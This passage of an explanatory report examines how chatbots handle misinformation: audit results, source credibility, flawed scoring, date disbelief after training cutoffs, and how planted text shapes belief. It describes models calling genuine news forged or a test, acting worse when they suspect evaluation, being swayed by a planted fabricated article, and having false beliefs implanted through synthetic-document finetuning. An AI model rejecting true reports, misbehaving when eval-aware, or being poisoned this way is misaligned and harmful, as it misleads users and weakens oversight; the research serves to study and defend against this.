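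Readers can miss a correction that comes late in a chatbot's answer. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the claim to the magazine Le Point, which had never published it. Pro-Russian sites had spread a video that imitated the magazine. Meta AI did give a good reason for doubt, that it could find no confirmation from the French or Ukrainian government, but not until the sixth paragraph. NPR did not count the answer as a debunk.

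NPR also compared the chatbots with ordinary search engines, this time counting a chatbot's answer as a failure only if it never challenged the false story. A search engine failed if the only relevant links on its first page repeated the story uncritically. The chatbots failed less often, even though this standard is generous to search engines, which could pass with one good link among several bad ones.

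The AI summaries above search results failed more often than the links below them. Overall, they still debunked most of the narratives. Google's summaries usually did so, Bing's usually did not, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. Bing showed a summary for fewer than half of the 30 questions, so its result is based on fewer than 15 answers. Google objected that many of the "failed" responses offered useful context and links, and that people rarely ask such questions.

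These 15 narratives were easier to check than most claims on low-quality pages, because some had circulated for months and NewsGuard had investigated all of them. Nobody had investigated Germain's claim about a hot dog championship when chatbots first repeated it. NPR also cites a working paper by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich, who found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce.

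The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) tested chatbots closer to when a false claim appears. In a trial that began in February, it asked several models neutral questions about material it was checking, before and after it published its own article. It recorded 39 major errors in five months. For example, ChatGPT, Grok and two versions of Gemini accepted an AI-generated picture of Earth as a real photograph from the Artemis II moon mission.

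The list of errors after publication is much shorter, with six entries, five of which repeat an earlier mistake. Both Gemini versions still accepted the Artemis picture, and Grok still accepted a fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant. Chatbots can therefore repeat an error even after a correction is published. The shorter list may mean that corrections usually help, but reports by other outlets or updates to the models could also have reduced the errors.

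Full Fact's list of errors does not give an error rate, and most of its cases involved pictures or videos, which a chatbot may be unable to trace with a text search. Full Fact also used APIs, the interfaces for software developers, which can behave differently from the apps that most people use.

### Which pages the answers rely on

Chatbots often use sites that pose as local newspapers when those sites have covered the subject of a question. Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026) quotes a September NewsGuard audit of 12 such sites, six left-leaning and six right-leaning. NewsGuard asked each of seven chatbots 24 questions about candidates and issues the sites had recently covered.

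| Chatbot | Answers that cited a partisan site |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 70.8% |
| Copilot | 54.2% |
| Perplexity | 54.2% |
| Claude | 50.0% |
| Gemini | 41.7% |
| Meta AI | 37.5% |
| Grok | 29.2% |

The overall rate was 48.2%, and only one of the 168 answers mentioned that the site was partisan. The chatbots cited left-leaning sites three times as often as right-leaning ones. NewsGuard's analysts suggest that this may reflect how much the left-leaning sites publish more than any political bias in the chatbots.

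These figures are probably higher than the rate for election questions in general, because NewsGuard built its questions from the sites' own coverage. They also do not measure how often chatbots mislead voters, since an answer can cite a partisan site for something true. The near-total lack of warnings is more worrying, because readers who do not know a site is partisan cannot allow for what it leaves out.

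NPR found a similar rate in October for the network that includes the Kalamazoo Beacon. According to Bot Mutiny, ChatGPT cited the network in 19 answers, about half of those NPR collected. Huo reports that Google's products avoided promoting these sites. But Gemini had cited partisan sites in 10 of its 24 answers to NewsGuard, so a search company can evidently keep one network out of its answers and still let others in.

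In *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025) examined the quality of the pages that chatbots cite and whether the chatbots' answers follow those pages. They took 100 claims that fact-checkers had debunked, 20 each on health, climate change, American politics, the war in Ukraine and local matters. They phrased each claim in six ways, three from a user who wanted to check it and three from one who believed it. In the second half of 2025, they entered all 600 prompts into each of four chatbots through the chatbot's ordinary web page.

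The researchers judged the sources mainly by their Media Bias/Fact Check ratings and left out sites without a rating. They judged the answers by having a language model split each one into single factual statements, find the five passages in the cited pages most relevant to each statement, and decide whether those passages supported it.

| Chatbot | Credible sources | Non-credible sources | Chats that cited a disinformation site | Statements that the cited pages supported |
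|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.2% | 2.3% | 14% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5 | 71.4% | 2.0% | 15% | 84.5% |
| Perplexity | 86.3% | 0.7% | 3.5% | 86.0% |
| Qwen Chat | 80.0% | 1.1% | 4% | 74.1% |

Non-credible sources were rare, but GPT-5 cited about 20 sources per chat, so roughly one chat in seven included a disinformation site. Qwen Chat seldom cited a non-credible source, but when it did, about 60% of the factual statements in the answer relied on such sources.

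The chatbots mostly wrote what their cited pages supported, so the quality of an answer depends heavily on which pages the search returns. This fits NPR's results, in which state-aligned sites appeared more often in Claude's answers when it failed to debunk a narrative than when it succeeded. That correlation does not prove that the sites caused the failures, since a shortage of good sources on a question would produce both.

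Chatbots had the most difficulty with local claims. Credible pages supported between 53% and 67% of the statements in answers about them, depending on the chatbot, compared with 81% to 87% for health. The researchers attribute this to a shortage of credible local information. Because of the same shortage, a lack of coverage by better sources is not evidence that a report about a small firm is false.

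The wording of the question mattered less. When the user seemed to believe the claim, the share of non-credible sources rose from 1.8% to 2.7% for GPT-4o and barely changed for the others. GPT-5's share of credible sources was 85.8% in the 58 chats where it switched to a slower "thinking" mode and 69.8% in the rest. But GPT-5 selected the mode itself, so differences between the questions may explain part of the gap.

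Vykopal and colleagues mostly used long-standing claims, and the chatbots could find articles debunking them. GPT-4o and GPT-5 each cited at least one fact-checking site in about 89% of chats. A chatbot asked about a takeover reported yesterday on five content farms would have no fact-check to cite.

When a search returns several pages, the model also has to choose among them, and the outlet's name strongly influences that choice. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 fairly small models with real outlets. In one experiment, each model saw two equivalent versions of the same story under different outlet names and was asked which met higher journalistic standards. Because the content was equivalent, a consistent choice revealed a preference for the name. Larger models generally had stronger preferences, and models with strong preferences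 tended to agree with one another.

The researchers then asked models to choose one of three real articles about each of 3,855 news events. The articles came from AllSides, a site that presents left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning coverage of the same story. When the researchers swapped the outlet names, the balance of choices shifted noticeably, and models chose right-leaning articles more often when these were labelled as coming from a left-leaning or centrist outlet. Telling the models not to favour any source had little effect and sometimes strengthened the preference.

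An outlet's name is evidence only if the outlet published the story, as the false attribution to Le Point shows. Khan and colleagues found that many models trust an outlet's name, web address and social media accounts about equally if they look alike, and warn that impersonators could exploit this. Models can also trust a genuine account too little. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons when given the outlet's name, but in only 53% when given its genuine account name, @apfactcheck.

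These experiments measured which article a model would select, not whether it accepted the article's claims as true. Selection can still affect which claims a model accepts, because a model that skips the only accurate page may never use the evidence on it.

### Why the audits disagree

NewsGuard's older audits suggest a much worse record than NPR's experiment does. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims in 35% of their answers in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Over the same year, the chatbots went from declining to answer 31% of prompts to declining none, as more of them gained web search.

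Whether the chatbots got better or worse depends on how one scores **abstention**, which means declining to answer or saying that the evidence is inconclusive.

| | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Declined to answer | 31% | 0% |
| Debunked the claim | 51% | 65% |
| False claims as a share of answers given | 26% | 35% |

NewsGuard's headline uses the first row, in which the error rate nearly doubled. But its usual "fail rate" adds the first two rows, and NewsGuard (2025) acknowledges that this fell from 49% to 35%. The last row leaves out abstentions and shows a smaller deterioration than the headline. All three measures describe the same audits correctly. Abstaining is worse than debunking a claim that a search can easily refute, but it does less harm than repeating the claim, and the fail rate hides this difference by counting abstentions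 and repetitions equally.

NewsGuard and NPR also used different prompts. According to NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor*, each regular audit tests chatbots on ten false claims, using three kinds of prompt for each. The "innocent" prompt is a neutral question, the "leading" prompt assumes that the claim is true, and the "malign actor" prompt is meant to elicit misinformation. NPR used only the first two kinds. A chatbot that writes a propaganda article on request has failed to refuse a harmful task, but it may not have mistaken the claim for fact.

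The mix of prompts can change what an average means. Suppose a chatbot corrects a false claim for every user who asks a neutral question, repeats it for 25% of leading prompts and writes 80% of the propaganda that malign actors request. Its average across the three kinds of prompt is 35%, although it never misleads anyone who asks a neutral question. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* defends the leading and malign prompts because real users approach chatbots with assumptions and agendas. That is a good reason to test them, but the results are more useful when auditors report each kind of prompt separately.

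The choice of claims makes a further difference. A list of NewsGuard's own audits includes these results from 2026:

- Claude repeated pro-Kremlin falsehoods 15% of the time when the questions resembled those of typical users.
- Leading chatbots repeated pro-China falsehoods 24% of the time in English and 33% in Mandarin.
- Mistral's Le Chat repeated state-sponsored falsehoods about the Iran war half the time.

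Each regular audit tests only ten claims, so the result can also change a great deal from month to month. In *AI False Claims Monitor*, Talbot and Olson (2025) counted 94 false answers and 38 abstentions among 330 responses in June 2025, a fail rate of 40%. The rate was 25% in July, according to NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025). A swing that large would almost never happen by chance if all 330 answers were independent, but eleven chatbots that search the same web will often fail on the same claims. In the extreme case where they all succeed or fail together, an audit has only ten independent results, and a true rate of 30% would have a standard error of about 14 percentage points. A few easier claims in July could therefore explain the whole improvement.

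The sharpest disagreement is about Perplexity. Euronews (2025) reports that Perplexity's rate of false answers in NewsGuard's audits rose from zero in August 2024 to 46% in August 2025. Vykopal and colleagues, using data from the second half of 2025, found that Perplexity cited the most credible sources of the four chatbots they tested. The age of the claims probably explains part of the difference. NewsGuard tests claims in the month they are spreading, before many corrections exist, whereas 35% of Perplexity's citations in the other study were to fact-checking sites. The two teams also measured different things, since NewsGuard scored the answers and Vykopal and colleagues scored the citations and the support for each statement.

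Reported failure rates can be even higher when failure is defined broadly. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study in which Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions. Their answers about elections "failed on accuracy, bias, or source selection 90% of the time", but only about 36% contained a factual error. The other failures involved bias or choice of sources, on which careful judges may disagree.

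NewsGuard has a commercial interest in finding that chatbots repeat false claims. It sells AI companies its database of false claims and custom tests of their models. Since June 2026 it has also sold a competing news chatbot for $6 a month. In the launch announcement, NewsGuard (2026) stated that leading AI models spread false claims on controversial topics 35% of the time. It did not date the figure, which was the result for August 2025. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026) gives a lower rate, just over 28%.

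This interest is a reason to read the headlines carefully, but not to dismiss the data. NewsGuard publishes its scoring rules and offers prompts to researchers who want to verify its findings. In the July experiment, NewsGuard chose the narratives and collected the chatbots' answers, but NPR scored them, and the result favoured companies whose products compete with NewsGuard's.

### A test that blanket denial would pass

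NPR's experiment and NewsGuard's regular audits tested chatbots only on false claims. A program that answered every question with "No, that is false, and the story comes from a disinformation campaign" would therefore have debunked all 15 of NPR's narratives and scored higher than all six chatbots.

ChatGPT's denial of Maduro's capture in January had the same form. An auditor who believed that the capture was a hoax would have scored the denial as an excellent debunk. "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?" and "Why did the United States invade Venezuela?" both assume that an event happened, and only evidence about the events can show which premise to reject. A test that contains only questions with false premises, like the first, rewards chatbots for habitually rejecting premises.

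A test that uses only false claims cannot measure calibration either. Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster assigns a probability of 0.8 to 100 claims, 80 of which are true, and 0.2 to another 100, 20 of which are true. An auditor who selects only the false claims gets 20 rated at 0.8 and 80 rated at 0.2. The forecaster considered the first 20 probably true, so the auditor reports a failure rate of 20%.

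The effect is clearer with a score that takes the credences into account, such as the average squared difference between each credence and the truth, where a true claim counts as 1 and a false one as 0. Lower scores are better.

| | All 200 claims | Only the 100 false claims |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated forecaster | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Somebody who gives every claim 0 | 0.50 | 0 |

The calibrated forecaster scores much better on the full set than the person who denies everything, but the denier gets a perfect score on the false claims alone. An auditor also can't check calibration using only false claims, because the share that are true is zero at every level of credence.

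The scoring rules can also penalise honest uncertainty. NewsGuard counts an answer as misinformation if it repeats the claim "only with a caveat urging caution", and NPR required a direct correction at the start. Both rules make sense for claims that good sources have already refuted, since a model should be almost certain those are false. They would be wrong for the takeover reported on five content farms, where "a few unreliable sites report this, and it is probably false" may be the most accurate answer available.

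The audits are still good evidence about credulity. Repeating a claim is a mistake when a search can find a clear refutation, and chatbots did this often enough in 2026 to matter. But fewer such mistakes in next year's audits would not show whether the models had become better at telling true reports from false ones or had just begun to deny more claims.

Full Fact also caught some errors in which chatbots rejected true information, because its material included real footage and true background facts. Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled a genuine video of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates as AI-generated, and still did so after Full Fact published its article. Grok wrongly stated that Zohran Mamdani was not the mayor of New York. An audit made only of false claims could not have found either mistake. A fairer design, such as the one in Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle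 at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, scores models across every possible verdict, so a model cannot do well by always giving the same one.

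## Why do models reject true reports of events after their cutoff?

ChatGPT seems to have denied Maduro's capture without searching for news of it. Other models have rejected accurate reports that were already in their input. One cause is **date disbelief**, a model's failure to accept that the present is later than its training data suggests. If a model assumes the year is 2024, a genuine article from 2026 looks like a forgery, fiction or part of a test.

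### Gemini 3 and the date

On 17 November 2025, the day before Google released Gemini 3, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried to convince the model that the year was 2025. BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued* reports that the model's training data apparently ended in 2024 and that it assumed the year was still 2024. Karpathy showed it news articles and pictures as proof. In his account, which *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine* reproduces, the model accused him of making them with AI and listed "dead giveaways" of fakery in real Wikipedia entries and image search results.

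Karpathy then realised that he had left the model's search tool off. When he turned it on, Gemini 3 confirmed the headlines he had shown it, replied "My internal clock was wrong" and apologised. He thought he had probably been using an early version with an outdated system prompt, the text a developer places ahead of every conversation. An old date in that prompt would have given the model some reason to doubt the date he gave, but it would not explain why the model found signs of forgery in genuine pages.

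The doubts continued after the release, even with search switched on. In February 2026, Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered that Pete Hegseth led the Department of War. But the reasoning displayed with the answer treated news pages from 2026 as satire or an alternate reality because they mentioned a second Trump term. For other questions, the reasoning described real language models such as GPT-5.2 as speculative, and search results about Vice President JD Vance as simulated material for a test. The prompt gave the correct date, 12 February 2026, but the reasoning described this as further evidence of a test.

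Nearly all of the final answers were reasonable, because the model used the search results as if they described a hypothetical world. An audit of the answers alone would have missed the model's doubts. Such doubts still use time and computation, and a model without a search tool can express them to the user, as happened in Karpathy's conversation.

Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, a June 2026 post by the company's interpretability team, describes a way to measure the problem. The team gives a model 800 prompts that ask for summaries of documents dated 2026, and an automated grader counts how often the model's reasoning or answer expresses doubt about the date. Models other than Gemini also have the problem. A commenter on the post ran a quick, informal test and found date disbelief in Google's open Gemma models, but not much more than in Qwen, a model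 from the Chinese company Alibaba.

### From a gap in the training data to a charge of forgery

In denials like these, the model treats an event's absence from its training data as a sign that the event did not happen, even when the event would have come after the cutoff. It then makes a second mistake by treating the pages that report the event as forged, which is an obvious explanation if the event is invented.

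*HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for systems that check academic references, tests whether a model can tell real papers from invented ones. GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 75.9% of the real papers that appeared after its cutoff, and the researchers conclude that models treat unfamiliar papers as suspicious. An unfamiliar title is a reasonable warning sign in a field the model knows well, but not for papers published after the cutoff, because the real ones are unfamiliar too.

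A calculation shows how a bad prior leads to the second mistake. Suppose a model assigns a probability of only 1 in 1,000 to the year being 2025, and a user shows it a convincing article from that year. The model assigns a probability of 0.5 to a user doing this if the year is 2025, and 0.01 if it is 2024, since a few users play tricks. The article's likelihood ratio is therefore 50, and the posterior odds are 50 to 999. The probability that the year is 2025 rises to only about 5%, so a trick is still the better explanation under the model's estimates.

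More articles from the same user would barely help, because someone who forged one would probably forge more. The model's own search results are better evidence because the user does not control them. If it is 2025, a search might have a 90% chance of returning pages of 2025 headlines, compared with a 1 in 10,000 chance if it is 2024. Seeing those pages would then raise the probability that it is 2025 from 5% to 99.8%. This may be why Gemini 3 changed its answer only after Karpathy turned on the search tool.

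A model that suspects it is being tested can reject even this correction. Whoever designed the test could also have simulated the search results, so the model no longer treats them as independent of the user's claim. Gemini reasoned this way in February.

The main fault in the example is the prior of 1 in 1,000. Companies usually release a model months after its training data ends, and people keep using it for a year or more. A model should therefore expect the present to be well past its cutoff, even if it knows only that somebody has asked it a question. If it had given a 95% chance that the year was 2025 or later, the user's first article would have raised that to 99.9%.

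### Which year a model assumes

The training text probably explains part of this bad prior. Any passage in it that describes a year after the cutoff has to be a forecast, a plan, fiction or a mistake. If a model learns to associate later dates with fiction, the association is accurate for its training data but becomes misleading once people use the model in those years.

In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) used two methods to measure what year models assume it is. To find the implied year, they gave a model unfinished sentences such as "In 1960 there", with a range of years, and looked at which verb it predicted next. "Was" implies that the year is in the past, and "will" implies that it is still to come. They took the implied year to be the first one for which the model preferred present or future verbs to past ones.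 To find the stated year, they asked the model directly for the current year.

The implied year comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, which uses ordinary text. In 13 models with no further training, it differed from the end of the training data by about ten months on average. The stated year comes mainly from supervised finetuning, a later stage in which developers train the model on example answers. Before finetuning, two versions of the open model OLMo 2 gave years that averaged between 2011 and 2016, depending on the version and stage of pretraining, although their data ran to 2023. After finetuning, both answered 2023 every time.

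The two years also depend on different processes inside the model. For the implied year, the researchers found a small component of the model's internal state, at the last digits of the year in the prompt, that controls the tense. When they replaced it with the same component from a prompt about another year, the predicted tense changed to match that year. They found no component that consistently mattered for the stated year across different wordings of the question.

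Correcting the year a model states can therefore leave its implied year unchanged. The researchers finetuned a small OLMo 2 model, with a billion weights, on examples with a dated system prompt. They then gave it system prompts that stated the current year, trying each of the 351 years from 1900 to 2250. Its stated year matched the prompt in 94.6% of cases, but its implied year matched in only 1.7%. For a version without the finetuning, the stated year matched in 50.7% of cases. Results varied widely among larger models from other families. Qwen3.5-27B's stated year always matched, and its implied year matched 53.3% of the time. For Gemma 3 27B, the stated year matched 29.6% of the time and the implied year 25.6%.

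The 1.7% figure overstates the problem for a chatbot, which usually needs a shift of only a year or two, because most of the 351 years were decades or centuries from the training data. The small model's implied year stayed between 2019 and 2030, so at most 12 of the 351 could have matched. When the prompt gave the year as 2029, the implied year moved to 2029.

Van Adrichem and colleagues' results could explain how a model can repeat the correct date from its prompt and still process a page from that year as if it described the future. The researchers did not test whether models with an outdated implied year reject more news.

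### Whether a model knows where its knowledge ends

To use its cutoff correctly, a model has to know roughly when its knowledge ends and which earlier facts it has retained. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, using 2,226 dated facts about the American economy from 1999 to 2026, such as monthly inflation, share prices and Federal Reserve decisions. In one version of each question, the model chose among possible values. In another, it also had to indicate whether it knew the value or was guessing.

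To measure knowledge, the researchers left out numbers that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's figure. They also gave equal weight to the Federal Reserve's decisions to raise, cut or hold rates. Random guessing would then score about 27%.

| Model | Correct answers | Facts it claimed to know | Correct when it claimed to know | Correct when it denied knowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
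| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 95% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 65% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 83% | 34% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43% | 48% | 58% | 29% |

GPT-5's score of 76% is too high to be explained by lucky guesses. If it had learned a share k of the facts and guessed the rest, its score would be k + 0.27(1 − k), which equals 76% when k is about 67%, far more than the 38% it claimed to know. For example, it denied knowing Intel's closing share price for January 2021 and then picked the right one, $55.51, from four options. Some correct answers may have come from extrapolating a trend, but a model's report that it has no record of something is poor evidence about what was in its training data.

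Llama 3.3 made the opposite error. Meta gives its cutoff as December 2023, but its accuracy fell to chance after the second quarter of 2021, and it still claimed knowledge of dates up to early 2023. If such a model relied on its official cutoff, it might treat its failure to recall an event from 2022 as evidence that the event didn't happen. Its knowledge of major news may extend further, because wars and elections are easier to remember than monthly exchange rates.

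GPT-5's accuracy and its claims of knowledge both dropped after the third quarter of 2024, the quarter of its official cutoff, and it disclaimed knowledge of essentially all later facts. So a model can have a good sense of where its knowledge ends. But the reference-checking test suggests that GPT-5.1, a closely related model, did not use it when asked to find fakes.

The wording of the question probably affects whether a model rejects a true report. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) describes a check in which researchers asked a model when each of 20 events happened, whether it had reliable knowledge of the event and what it could recall. The model placed eight events after its cutoff, including the 2024 Paris Olympics and the collapse of a bridge in Baltimore, and reported no reliable knowledge of them. That is the right response to an unfamiliar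 event, but a question that asks only "real or fake?" does not offer it as an option.

### What the example answers teach

Supervised finetuning can pass date disbelief from one model to another, because models often write the example answers used for training. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* compared finished Gemini models with versions that had gone through only pretraining and supervised finetuning. Later stages, such as reinforcement learning, in which developers reward the model for good results, made little difference on most safety tests. The versions without those stages also showed date disbelief.

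To find the source of date disbelief, Google DeepMind's interpretability team finetuned the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash on the same 10,000 prompts from OLMo's training set, varying only which model had written the answers. The finetuned model showed date disbelief when the answers came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not when they were OLMo's original answers, which came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. The team also tried answers from two other Chinese models, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1, and found that the finetuned model's rate of disbelief tended to follow that of the model that wrote the answers.

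The team then identified the 734 prompts for which either Gemini's or OLMo's answer mentioned a date, and changed only those:

- When it used Gemini's answers for the 734 prompts and OLMo's for the rest, date disbelief appeared.
- When it used OLMo's answers for the 734 prompts and Gemini's for the rest, date disbelief went away.
- When it used Gemini's answers throughout but left out the 734 prompts, date disbelief barely fell.

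The last result is surprising because removing bad examples is the obvious fix. The model still has to respond when a date comes up, and without any examples about dates, it seems to infer a response from the other 9,266 answers. The team suggests that date disbelief fits the general character of Gemini's answers well enough to return without direct examples. Milder expressions of doubt may also have got past the filter. The researchers don't know which features of the remaining answers produce the disbelief.

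The origin of the habit is also uncertain. An older model that treated dates after its own cutoff as doubtful may have written some of the example answers. A newer model trained on those answers would learn to treat such dates the same way, even if its own training data covered them.

A model may be more likely to reject true reports if it suspects it is being tested. Developers do test models with invented documents and simulated tools, so the suspicion is sometimes correct. *Models May Behave Worse When Eval Aware* reports that Gemini sometimes interprets an artificial environment as a puzzle, or as a simulation without consequences in which it should play along. This reasoning sometimes led to more undesirable actions. A model that regards the news as part of a game may still summarise it correctly, but it has less reason to be careful when acting on it.

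### Does suspicion protect against planted text?

One argument for suspicion is that people do plant false pages, and models are easily fooled by them. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, tested how easily this happens in systems that search the news to forecast share prices and other events. They wrote a fabricated article for each question and placed it among the articles the model read. When a model's original share-price forecast contradicted the fabricated article, the article reversed the forecast in 82% of cases. The figure was 74% for questions from prediction markets and a forecasting benchmark.

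The researchers also showed four models articles about events after the models' cutoffs, one at a time, and asked whether each article was fabricated. The last column of the table gives the likelihood ratio of a flag, which is the first figure divided by the second.

| Model | Fabricated articles flagged | Genuine articles flagged | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 100% | 53.3% | 1.9 |
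| GPT-5.6 | 100% | 41.7% | 2.4 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 91.8% | 19.9% | 4.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 68.1% | 1.5 |
| All four | 97.9% | 45.7% | 2.1 |

A flag is weak evidence that an article is fabricated, because the models flagged much genuine news along with nearly every fake. If 10 of every 1,000 articles were fabricated, a model with the average rates would flag all or nearly all of the 10 fakes and about 452 of the 990 genuine articles, so about 98% of the articles it flagged would be genuine.

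The absence of a flag is also quite informative, since 54.3% of genuine articles go unflagged against 2.1% of fabricated ones, a ratio of about 26 to 1. But this protection is easy to get around. A genuine article with one altered figure passed the researchers' filter. When they combined the filter with a second defence, the forecasting system stopped small attacks but also discarded 39% of the genuine news it retrieved.

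The models rarely showed suspicion when it would have helped. In the forecasting task, which asked them to weigh evidence but not whether an article was real, their written reasoning questioned the fabricated event only 4% to 6% of the time. The same models doubted nearly half of the genuine news when they were asked about fakes.

Treating the search results as hypothetical, as Gemini 3 did in February, would have offered little protection against a planted story either. The model still answered from those results, so it might have repeated the story.

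Models do better when they can compare articles. When Zhang and Stadie told models that exactly one of five articles was fabricated, the models identified it 94% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. A doubt about sourcing is also more useful than a doubt about the date, because it distinguishes some fakes from some genuine news, which a date after the cutoff does not do. In one forecasting system, a supervising model noted in 29% of attacked runs that the event rested on a single report or was missing from other coverage. The supervisor rarely acted on this doubt, because the system let it replace the forecast only when its confidence was high.

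### Remedies

The easiest remedy is to put the current date in the system prompt. A model needs some training to use it, as the gap between 50.7% and 94.6% for the small OLMo model suggests. The date also has to be correct. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) found that some Llama models refused to answer questions when the prompt gave a date such as 1 July 1963, saying the date was not valid. The prompt also stated a cutoff of December 2023, so the objection was reasonable. The false date lowered accuracy on a general knowledge test by 18.8 percentage points. Changing the stated cutoff to 1900, so that 1963 came after it, eliminated the loss. The experiment used only 96 questions, but it suggests that some models respond to whether the stated current date comes after the cutoff.

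Stating a date in the prompt can change how often a model claims to know an outcome more than it changes the accuracy of its answers. When Qian and colleagues told GPT-5 to answer as if the date were in the past, the share of answers in which it claimed to already know the outcome fell from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy only fell from 76% to 75%. Gemini 3's reasoning in February is a worse case, because the correct date in the prompt made the model more suspicious.

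It may help more to explain what the date implies, though the effect can differ between models. In the reference-checking test, *HALLMARK* told models to answer "uncertain" if a paper might have appeared after their training data ended, or if they could not recall it with confidence. GPT-5.1 then wrongly flagged none of the real recent papers it still judged. But it also answered "uncertain" for 52.7% of the papers from before its cutoff, so much of the improvement came from declining to judge. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was more selective. It answered "uncertain" for 48.9% of papers from after its cutoff and 8.7% of earlier ones, and its false-alarm rate on the papers it did judge fell by half.

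Searching helps more directly because it supplies the missing evidence. It resolved Karpathy's argument with Gemini 3, and ChatGPT corrected its answer about Maduro once it searched. But the model has to decide to search before it denies the event, and then accept that the results are real. In February, Gemini 3 searched first but still struggled to accept the results.

Training on good examples is the most promising remedy for that problem. Google DeepMind's experiment removed date disbelief by replacing about 7% of the example answers, though nobody had written the replacements for this purpose. Examples written to show a model meeting unfamiliar news and accepting that time has passed might work even better. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) mentions an earlier approach, in which researchers finetuned a model on dated text to match its knowledge to a chosen year. Both methods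 require access to the weights, so a company that builds on another company's model may have to rely on prompts and search.

The examples should teach the model to get the date from the prompt or a search, and to allow for a long gap since its cutoff. When van Adrichem and colleagues shifted every year in the finetuning data by the same amount, the model's stated year shifted by that amount too. A model whose examples are all set in 2026 might therefore still answer 2026 in 2028. The small OLMo model learned to read the year from its prompt even though every training example gave the year as 2023.

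This kind of training could also make a model more likely to accept false reports. Google DeepMind measured doubt about genuine dates but did not report whether the corrected model accepted more forged articles. A developer could reduce the risk by adding forged articles with recent dates to the training data, along with genuine ones that look equally surprising, so that the model can't tell them apart by date alone. It would then have to judge each article by who published it and what other sources report.

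## What does a model come to believe when such text is in its training data?

Suppose the takeover reported on five content farms never happened, and nobody corrects the story. An AI company may later collect all five pages in a crawl and train its next model on them. A chatbot that finds the pages in a search can judge them by their addresses, their dates and the lack of coverage from better sources, but training includes no step for making that judgment.

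### What training rewards

For each token in a document, the training program computes a penalty, called the loss, equal to −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. If the text reads "the company bought its rival" and the model gave "bought" a probability of 0.01, the loss is 4.6. Raising that probability to 0.1 halves the loss to 2.3. The calculation is the same whether or not the takeover happened, and it doesn't make the model store a judgment of the page's reliability along with its content.

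Training a model to predict text can still reward it for tracking truth, because false statements tend to occur together. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) analysed news articles in which annotators had labelled events as certainly true or certainly false. Two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as expected by chance. This is only a rough guide, because such labels are based on how an article describes an event, without independent checks.

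The researchers then trained small models on artificial examples, each containing two statements that were either both correct or both random. A model that can tell from the first statement which kind of example it has will predict the second one better. This can improve its predictions by at most 1 bit per example if half the examples are correct, and by at most 0.08 bits if 99% are. Even when 99% of examples were correct, the models first memorised individual facts and later developed an internal signal that separated true statements from false ones.

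In that experiment, the "true" answer was the one that occurred most often for a given subject. A model can use frequency to recognize a false page only if other training text covers the same subject, and no other text covers the invented takeover.

Frequency also helps true claims when sources disagree, because errors tend to scatter. Suppose half the training text gives the right answer and the other half is split evenly among ten wrong ones. A model that reproduces those frequencies gives the right answer 50% of the time and each wrong one 5%. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) measured the right answer's share against all the wrong ones together. When the errors followed a pattern that the model could learn, that share fell from 5 points above the neutral level to 7 points below it, although the right answer still beat the particular wrong one. Content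 farms that copy one invention all repeat the same error, so true claims don't get the advantage that comes from scattered errors.

### How deeply a planted claim takes hold

Researchers study this with **synthetic document finetuning**, which trains a model further on machine-written documents that all treat a chosen claim as true. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) used it to plant 24 false claims, usually one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. For each claim, a language model wrote 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, such as news articles, textbook passages and academic papers. The researchers mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained Llama on the mixture. Writing the documents for one claim cost about $80, or $16 with a cheaper model.

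They then tested how deep the belief went in three ways:

- **Generality.** Does the model use the claim in tasks that never mention it? After training on the false claim that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F (the usual figure is 350°F), the model had to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget.
- **Robustness.** Does the belief survive a challenge? The researchers told the model that its training had included something false and asked it to reason from first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a text that contained the claim, and had Claude 4 Sonnet argue against the claim for four turns.
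- **Internal representation.** Does the claim look like a true one inside the model? The researchers trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal state, to separate true statements from false ones.

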